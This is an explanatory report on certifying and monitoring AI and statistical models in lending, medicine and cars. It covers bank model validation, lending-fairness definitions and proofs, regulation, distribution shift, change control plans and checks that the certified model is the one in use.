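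2. Staff who did not build the model examine its theory, data and code. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and authority to force a change.
3. The validators compare the model's predictions with what happened.
4. The bank repeats these tests for as long as it uses the model.

Suppose the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 new borrowers would default, and 520 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the number by more than about 40, so the validators should look for a cause. But defaults are not independent in a recession, which makes many people default at once. The model may still rank borrowers well despite underestimating the total.

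Internal validators can see the code, the data and the outcomes, which most outside certifiers can't. But they work for the company that profits from the model, and in ISO terms they count as the maker, however independent their department is.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's internal validators approved a new model for estimating how much a portfolio of credit derivatives could lose on a bad day. The new estimate was about half the old one, which brought the traders back under their risk limit. The bank reported the following year that the estimate was lower partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion. The validators had required little testing against past results, and may have hurried because the traders' unit was pressing for approval. The case supports better testing more than it supports outside certification,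 because a certifier who read only the documents could easily have missed the spreadsheet error too.

### The rules in 2026

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance introduced in the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance keeps independent validation, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is also explicitly unenforceable, and banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring it.

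The guidance excludes generative models and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A neural network that estimates the risk of default fits the definition of a model, but a language model that summarises loan applications does not. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under the general expectations for all their activities. Even so, banks now have the least specific guidance for the models that are hardest to validate. The regulators planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI.

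In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They cover similar steps and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. They don't exclude generative AI, and they make a named senior manager responsible for the bank's model-risk framework. *Contextual AI governance framework*, by the software vendor Aveni, notes that Britain has no financial rules specific to AI, but lenders must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to seek good outcomes for retail customers. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for credit scoring start in December 2027, and providers will assess their own compliance.

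### A certification pilot at a Canadian bank

The best-known attempt to bring outside certification into finance took place in 2023 at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, had designed a scheme for certifying automated lending. *The Responsible AI Certification Program* (Responsible AI Institute, 2022) describes the scheme's 89 questions on fairness, explainability, accountability, consumer protection, robustness, and data and operations. The Institute and an unnamed financial institution had spent a year adapting these questions to lending.

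When the Responsible AI Institute announced the pilot in 2022, it said an accredited outside auditor would carry out each assessment. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (April 2023) still described the pilot as an assessment by the accounting firm EY of ATB's automated lending.

The Standards Council of Canada's AI accreditation pilot certified a recommender system rather than a lending model. The Council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) explains that ATB chose Next Best Conversation, which suggests to staff what to discuss with a customer. The pilot classed it as a "low-risk, low agency" system and adjusted the required scores accordingly.

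There were two separate assessments:

| | ATB as an organisation | Next Best Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | EY | Responsible AI Institute, with technical help from the company Fairly AI |
| Requirements | A draft of ISO/IEC 42001 | The Institute's own scheme, with about 100 questions |
| Evidence | ATB's existing practices and records | ATB's answers and documents, and some tests |
| Result | A list of gaps, and a better risk-mitigation score | Provisional certification |

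The Institute wrote the scheme, adapted it to the system, scored the answers and issued the certificate. There was no formal auditor. As the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* acknowledges, ATB was a member of the Institute, which depended on industry members for its funding, and ATB had built up its responsible-AI work with the Institute's support. A failure would have reflected badly on both ATB and the scheme. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) gives preventing such conflicts of interest as a reason for using a third party.

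In the Institute's defence, it did not coach ATB during the pilot, which was partly meant to find faults in the scheme. The people who wrote the questions were well placed to notice which ones didn't work, and they removed or changed about five. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence about the questions, though weak evidence about the system.

EY and ATB had the most difficulty with the inventory, the first step in managing model risk. They could not be sure that ATB's list of AI models was complete, because employees can use open-source tools and suppliers build AI into ordinary business software. A bank also can't easily make suppliers accept its controls. Participants disagreed about what words such as "bias" covered, and the Institute found that it needed to clarify which performance figures suited each kind of system.

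ATB, a bank, scored better for risk mitigation on a Canadian government questionnaire after EY's assessment than before it. This suggests that ATB's procedures improved, but the bank answered the questions itself, and there was no other bank to compare it with.

The Standards Council called the pilot a success because the participants had learned so much. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It uses a pilot in the financial industry as a case study and proposes third-party certification of individual AI systems until regulation catches up. Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar, two of its seven authors, are former executive directors of the Responsible AI Institute. The proposal may still be right, but a pilot without an independent assessor or a high-stakes system can't show that such certification works for loans. The Institute (2026)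 has since launched a bank-led programme for testing autonomous financial AI.

### Three definitions of a fair lender

A certifier of a lending model would also have to decide what fairness means. There are three common definitions:

- Equal approval rates: the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal error rates: in each group, the lender refuses the same share of the people who would have repaid, and approves the same share of those who would have defaulted.
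- Calibration: a predicted risk means the same thing in each group. If the model gives some men and some women a 20% risk, 20% of those men and 20% of those women default.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and 750 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. Three lenders use different models, each fair by one definition. For simplicity, each model sorts people into two grades, and the lender approves everyone in the better one. The figures are for group A, then group B.

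| Model | Approved | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 60% / 60% | 28% / 16% | 24% / 36% | 90% / 70% |
| Equal error rates | 75% / 60% | 10% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 90% / 75% |
| Calibrated | 90% / 40% | 4% / 36% | 72% / 16% | 80% / 80% |

The calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of default to everyone it approves and a 70% risk to everyone it refuses, and these figures are correct for both groups. Yet a borrower who would repay is nine times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

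The conflict follows from arithmetic. If 75% of group A and 50% of group B are good borrowers, a lender that approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones in each group approves 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of group A, but 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of group B. The two approval rates can be equal only if the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often. Even a perfect model would approve 75% of group A and 50% of group B. When repayment rates differ, a model can sometimes meet two of the definitions, but it can meet all three only if its approvals are no better than a lottery.

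A certificate therefore has to specify one definition, and each has a drawback. Supporters of equal approval rates can argue that past discrimination may explain why group B repays less often, for example because its members had to pay higher interest. Critics can reply that the first lender makes loans to group B that go bad 30% of the time, and that a default harms the borrower as well as the bank.

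Some of the definitions are also easier to check than others. A lender can calculate its approval rates from its records, but not its error rates, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on many of those loans.

### What American lenders test

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team for this testing. But the lenders used different tests and thresholds, partly because regulators had never prescribed any.

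One common test divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the table above, the ratio is 1.0 for the first model, 0.8 for the second and 0.44 for the third. One lender instead compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the gap worse. If past rates were the same as in the example, the third model would pass this test despite having the lowest approval ratio, because it correctly predicts that 25% of group A and 50% of group B will default.

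When a model fails a fairness test, lenders usually look for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few lenders build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance, which is more likely to find a good alternative than removing inputs one by one. Executives then decide whether to use it, and some modelling teams reject any loss of accuracy. One specialist thought rejecting any loss was inconsistent, because lenders already let models lose some accuracy over time before retraining them.

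Many lenders also keep data on race and sex from the people who build the models, to avoid any suggestion that the models use it. Some don't let the developers see the test results either. An engineer described developers who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Withholding the results helps keep the test independent but makes the fault harder to fix.

The study chose interviewees for their experience rather than at random, so it can't show how common each practice is. But they largely agreed that lenders do this work because examiners would ask about it, and they were less worried about private lawsuits.

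### Properties that are easier to state

Unlike fairness, the property that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score doesn't require anyone to define groups or know who repaid. A developer can guarantee it by design, for example by using a formula that always adds points for income, or a verifier can check it over a whole range of inputs.

The specification of this property has to state that related inputs move together. Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month and pays €500 a month on her debts, and the model also takes in the ratio of debt payments to income, 25%. If her income rises to €2,500, the ratio falls to 20%. If a verifier raised her income but left the ratio at 25%, the new inputs would describe someone who pays €625 a month, so the test would compare two people with different debt payments.

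A credit model that never penalises higher income can still discriminate, since it can reward income in every group and still treat the groups differently. Ease of proof is a poor reason to choose a property, but a lender should probably certify this one anyway, because a model that penalised higher income would be hard to defend.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A lender can use a zero-knowledge proof, the kind of cryptographic proof mentioned earlier, to show that its model has a stated property while keeping the model secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the lender can't find other parameters that fit it. The lender's software then produces a proof that the committed model has the property, and anyone can check that proof. A false statement has a negligible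 chance of passing.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to give each applicant a personal certificate of individual fairness, meaning that similar people get the same decision. Suppose a model refuses a foreign worker. The software calculates how far her other details would have to change before the decision changed, first with the form describing her as a foreign worker and then without. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, and the model refuses her both times, the certificate is 0.5. The model would also refuse anyone whose other details are within 0.5 of hers, whether or not they were a foreign worker.

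A certifier must compare the two decisions as well as the distances. A model that refused all foreign workers and approved everybody else would have no decision boundary near either version of the applicant, so the distances alone would make it look perfectly fair. The algorithm in the main text of *FairProof* takes the smallest distance without listing this comparison, so the certifier should confirm that the software performs it.

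On a German data set of loan applicants, producing a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and the certificate was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking one takes seconds. But the networks had only six to ten units in their hidden layers, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for very large models. The certificate also doesn't cover approval rates or discrimination through proxies such as part-time work. An applicant can learn from it that her refusal was stable, but not whether it was right.

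Other systems prove properties of groups. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, report proving the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They derive mathematical bounds on the model's fairness, so they don't have to run it on every applicant.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, used real American mortgage applications from 2022 to prove the gap between two groups' approval rates and, separately, how well calibrated the model was. Each proof covered 32,768 applications in 32 batches. The approval gap took less than four seconds per batch, or roughly two minutes in total, and calibration took about 15 seconds per batch, or roughly eight minutes in total. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap across the full set of test applications.

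These proofs establish the size of a gap, but somebody still has to decide what size is acceptable. A lender can also choose which property to prove. The third lender in the table, for example, could truthfully prove that its model is calibrated without mentioning that it approves 90% of one group and 40% of the other.

A proof guarantees only the calculation, so errors in the records can still distort the result. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had distorted the fairness figure, and they had to correct the data before continuing. A bank might also select favourable applicants, and they had only partly built a protection against this. They had designed nine checks around SR 11-7 and implemented two. Regulators had withdrawn SR 11-7 by the time they published the paper in August 2026.

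### The law on discriminatory models

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a lender bases decisions on a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason. A model can have a disparate impact even if its inputs exclude the applicant's sex.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau will no longer use statistical evidence of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement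 Standards*, 2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact.

Lenders still face other laws. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, prohibits disparate impact. States can also act. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one that its AI lending model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also prohibits indirect discrimination in lending unless the lender can justify it.

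The change may affect lenders' behaviour more than these remaining risks suggest. If Black and colleagues' interviewees are right that lenders test because of examinations, some will test less once examiners stop asking, even though they could still lose in court.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made credit decisions.

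New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records had received similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one has only ever been an authorised user of the other's card.

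The department did criticise Goldman's customer service and lack of transparency, which it thought had undermined trust in the decisions. The accusation had spread within days, but the department took 16 months to reach its finding. It also answered a narrower question than many people were asking, because treating people with similar records equally doesn't produce equal credit limits if women's records are shorter on average.

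Distrust of AI in finance is common. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 Americans. In that survey, 75% were at least somewhat concerned that AI in finance could lead to bias or unfair treatment, and only 8% thought current laws protected them adequately.

With a fairness certificate issued before the launch, Goldman could have answered the general accusation faster. But Hansson's wife, like the refused borrower, could not have learned from it why her limit was so low.

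## Keeping a certificate valid as data, models and uses change

If Goldman had obtained a fairness certificate before launching the Apple Card, it would have covered one version of the model and the kinds of applicant in the test data. Both could have changed within months. A certificate that is correct on the day of issue can become false or irrelevant in four ways:

- The inputs can change. A robotaxi company certifies its pedestrian detector in Phoenix and then sends the cars to Minneapolis, where people in hooded coats cross snowy streets.
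- The relation between inputs and outcomes can change. After interest rates rise, a borrower with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers is more likely to default.
- The model can change. A carmaker replaces the braking software overnight.
- The use can change. Family doctors adopt a skin-lesion classifier that the certifier tested only on a specialist clinic's patients.

Researchers use "distribution shift" both for changes in the inputs and for changes in how the inputs relate to outcomes. Some certificates stay valid under either kind of change. A proof that an applicant's recorded sex changes her predicted risk by at most half a percentage point still holds in a recession because it concerns only the model, though it lapses when the bank retrains the model. A certificate that the model predicts default rates accurately can become false in a recession even if the model hasn't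 changed.

Changes in data can have large effects. In WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, a model for finding tumours in tissue images was right 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 70% of the time on images from another hospital. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because Covid had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

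### When only the patients change

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 people. One patient in ten has the disease at the first clinic, and one in fifty at the second.

| | One in ten is ill | One in fifty is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Ill patients with a positive result | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 90 | 98 |
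| Positive results that are right | 50% | 16% |

The test gives the correct result for 900 of the 1,000 people in each clinic, so a certificate of 90% accuracy is still correct. But the second clinic will send more than five healthy people for further examination for every ill one. Its doctors need to change how they use the test, for example by confirming a positive result with another test before a biopsy. To warn them, the certificate could include how common the disease was among the patients in the trial.

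In practice, sensitivity often changes too. Specialists see more advanced melanomas, which are easier to recognise, so a classifier may miss a larger share of the melanomas that family doctors see.

### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. The maker must submit new evidence before that date, or the certificate lapses. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and at most four years for uses listed in Annex III. The body can renew it after a reassessment.

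An expiry date ends a certificate even if nobody has been monitoring the model. But it doesn't protect against changes before that date, such as a hospital replacing its scanners a week after certification.

RBC Borealis concedes that nobody knows how often to recertify a model, or what recertification should involve. To choose an interval, a certifier would have to know how quickly the model will deteriorate. Suppose each check costs C, and the monthly harm from the model starts at zero after each check and grows by h every month. With a check every T months, the average monthly cost is C/T for the checks plus hT/2 for the harm. This is lowest when T = √(2C/h). With C = €1 million and h = €20,000, the best interval is 10 months. If the harm grows a quarter as fast, the best interval doubles to 20 months.

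Nobody knows h in advance, and it may differ between two hospitals that use the same model. Harm also rarely grows steadily. A model can work well for three years and then fail within a week because of an epidemic or a new camera.

### Triggers from monitoring

With monitoring, when a model needs to be recertified depends on its performance instead of a fixed schedule. The maker chooses a performance measure, sets a limit and checks each new batch of cases. If the result for a batch crosses the limit, the maker has to restrict, retrain or recertify the model.

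Checking a model's predictions against outcomes is slow when the outcomes arrive late. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and its model correctly predicts that 4% will default within a year. In January, the true risk rises to 5%. The lender learns only the following January that about 50 of the first month's borrowers defaulted instead of 40, and chance alone could explain a difference of ten. After results arrive for four months of loans, the lender has seen about 200 defaults instead of 160, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. By then, it has made 16,000 loans using the wrong risk. Missed payments would give an earlier warning, but many people who miss one payment never default.

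The maker can get a faster warning by watching only the inputs. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that compares 34 features of new patients with those of earlier ones. With batches of 500 patients, it recognised every batch from a different hospital and raised no false alarms about patients from the same hospital. It was less reliable with batches of 25, but a clinic that sees ten relevant patients a week would need nearly a year to collect 500.

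As Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge, the detector can't pick up a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In the lending example, the applicants might look the same as before even though that relationship had changed. An alarm also doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because the model may still perform well on the new patients.

Neither the FDA nor EU law specifies which measure should trigger an update or a return to an older version, or at what level. A model's gradual deterioration doesn't count as an adverse event, so the FDA's adverse event database doesn't record it.

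### Approving changes in advance

Monitoring may show that a model needs an update, but the update can invalidate the certificate. In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, gives the details.

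For a skin-lesion classifier, such a plan might work like this, with invented details:

1. The maker describes the changes it intends to make. It will retrain the classifier once a year on new images of adults, and add a third camera of the same type.
2. It sets out how it will test each change. The new version must find at least 95% of melanomas in images from three clinics that supplied no training data, and do no worse than the old version for any skin tone.
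3. It assesses the risks, such as a new camera that distorts colours, and explains how the tests would expose them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the classifier.
5. If a new version passes, the maker can release it without another application, but should update the label and tell users. If it fails, the maker records the failure and keeps the old version.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the maker releases a version that has failed the plan's tests, the FDA can generally treat the device as illegal and may seize it. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how far these can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not let the maker replace the model without restriction.

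Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. The fixed targets keep small losses from adding up over successive updates, as they can along a line of 510(k) predicates.

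AEGIS also uses a fixed reference. In one simulated update, the sensitivity of a sepsis model fell from 72.3% to 70.2%. This was above the absolute minimum of 66% but too far below the original model's sensitivity, so the system referred the update to clinicians. With a fixed reference, however, the test data become outdated, so a new version could pass when tested on data from 2020 patients but fail on data from 2026 patients.

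Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) describes a study that found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. These counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because the FDA's records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, but for nine of them the agency's database disagreed with the device's own summary. Of the 24 AI devices newly cleared in March 2026, two had a plan (Innolitics, *March 2026*, 2026).

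A plan also permits updates without requiring them, and the FDA doesn't treat it as a deviation if a maker never carries them out. None of the public summaries for the 34 radiology devices described continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. A maker could therefore have an authorised plan and still leave a failing model unchanged.

Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a change that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. But the Act leaves open how detailed the specification must be, and EU medical-device law has no direct equivalent, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

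Retraining is a further problem because the same procedure can produce a good model one time and a bad one the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that when a provider retrains a system, the accuracy it declares should describe the training procedure, since accuracy can differ from one trained version to the next. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs produce an acceptable model, the provider would need 29 runs without a failure, which may be affordable for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The provider should still test the version it releases, which could be one of the unacceptable ones.

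### Updates over the air

Carmakers can update thousands of vehicles in one night. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, to drivers who were testing it. In some cars, a communication fault between two chips caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the update within hours and sent a corrected version within about two days. It recalled 11,704 cars and said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

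Remote updates spread the fault but also let Tesla repair it quickly. A carmaker can limit the damage by updating a few cars first. By the 3/r rule, the carmaker needs about 3,000 car-days, such as 300 cars for ten days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one car in 1,000 each day. If the update is an urgent safety repair, delaying it for ten days might do more harm than the fault the trial is meant to catch.

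In the United States, nobody had to approve version 10.3. By contrast, countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, including EU members and Japan, require the maker to assess before each update whether it could affect anything the authority approved. If it could, the authority must extend the approval before the maker sends the update. The maker also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update procedures. This system still relies on the maker to recognise the risk, and the maker could easily miss an unexpected fault between two chips.

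### Checking that the certified model is the one in use

Even if a certificate is still valid, a customer may not know whether it covers the model they are using. There are three main ways to check.

| Method | How it works | If someone compresses the model | If the supplier silently updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Anyone with the model file calculates a short string from it and compares this with the string on the certificate | The strings differ, even if every decision stays the same | The strings differ, but only someone with the new file can find out |
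| Hardware attestation | A chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result | The measurement differs | The measurement differs, and a customer who checks it every time will notice |
| Cryptographic proof | The supplier proves that an answer came from the model it committed to | The proof fails unless the certificate covers the compressed version | The supplier can't produce a valid proof for the old model |

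Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It could move an applicant's predicted risk from 9.98% to 10.02% and turn an approval into a refusal. All three methods detect the change to the model, but none shows whether it matters. The developer should therefore compress the model before certification. Rechecking only its accuracy afterwards isn't enough, because Shakhovska and colleagues found that compression undermined their certificate for explanations, while drift undermined the one for predictions.

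A fingerprint must cover more than the model's parameters. If a bank starts refusing applicants at an 8% risk instead of 10%, the model file stays the same, but the bank now refuses many applicants it would have accepted before.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the secret keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Cryptographic proofs avoid this weakness but take much more computation. In 2024, proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, which is too slow for driving and impractical for conversation.

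None of these methods shows that the model works. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) notes that attestation in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI on its servers, identifies the software release but doesn't establish that the release does its task correctly.

### Products built on a supplier's general-purpose model

These checks matter most when a company builds its product on a chatbot that runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier may change the model at any time, and the company can't calculate a fingerprint because it never receives the model file.

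Small changes to a model can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital's software uses a general-purpose model to read patients' messages and alerts a nurse whenever the model's answer begins with "URGENT". After an update, the model begins such answers with "This needs prompt attention" instead. It assesses the messages as accurately as before, but the nurse stops receiving alerts. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the format of answers and the topics refused among the things a supplier's model can influence.

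Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the model. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. The options it presents range from keeping internal records of each change to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

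A contract could require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available for a year. This would give the maker time to retest, but the maker would still have to move to a new version eventually. Alternatively, the maker could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It could then fingerprint the weights file and decide when to change it, but might have to accept a less capable model.

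Makers also know little about how suppliers train their models. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could cite in their applications. For closed models, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest weight escrow, in which the supplier deposits a copy of the model with a third party. An assessor could test that copy, and attestation could confirm that customers get the same model.

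None of this solves the problem that nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses beforehand. The use can change during a single conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that begins with general information and gradually becomes more directive. If a patient asks what blood thinners do and, ten messages later, whether to skip tonight's dose, a certificate for providing health information wouldn't cover the second answer.

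One option in the discussion paper is to test broad competence, somewhat as examiners test clinicians, and then confirm it with real cases. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Patients would get useful products sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. This approach would also require much better records of outcomes than doctors kept for stents. The paper is not policy, and it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

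### Continuous certification

Some researchers would replace the one-time certificate with a continuous one. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators require makers of medical AI to keep showing that its predicted risks are accurate and that its potential for harm stays within set limits. Regulators could then review a stable model less often and watch one near a limit more closely, instead of guessing a single review interval for every model.

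Frequent tests produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests a sound model every month, and each test has a 5% chance of failing it by chance alone. The model has a 46% chance of losing its certificate within a year. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4% per test brings the yearly figure below 5%, but it also lets faulty models keep their certificates for longer.

Repeated updates make it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. A maker that tries 20 useless updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its own procedure keeps changing. The paper aims to control false positives over the system's whole life, and the system can pass a study to a human expert instead of deciding.

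Makers of medical chatbots may want a second AI to grade answers after every update, because paying doctors to read thousands of them each month is too expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that this AI judge can also drift, and that judges from different model families can share errors. If two judges both score long answers higher, they may both rate a wordier version as better even though it has not helped patients. The paper proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selects under a change control plan. It acknowledges that the evidence is at an early stage, and several of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

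Others object to the cost of monitoring everything. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to existing safety procedures. Giving priority to serious harm makes sense, but predictability is a poor reason to stop monitoring a device. The test in the two clinics was entirely predictable, yet the share of its positive results that were correct fell from 50% to 16%.

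Under continuous certification, a model can also lose its certificate while people depend on it. AEGIS has a separate alarm for the model already in use, so it can signal that the latest update has failed and that the current version is unsafe too. A clinic's patients would still need their readings, so the certifier should require a fallback from the start, such as an agreement with a specialist who can take over.
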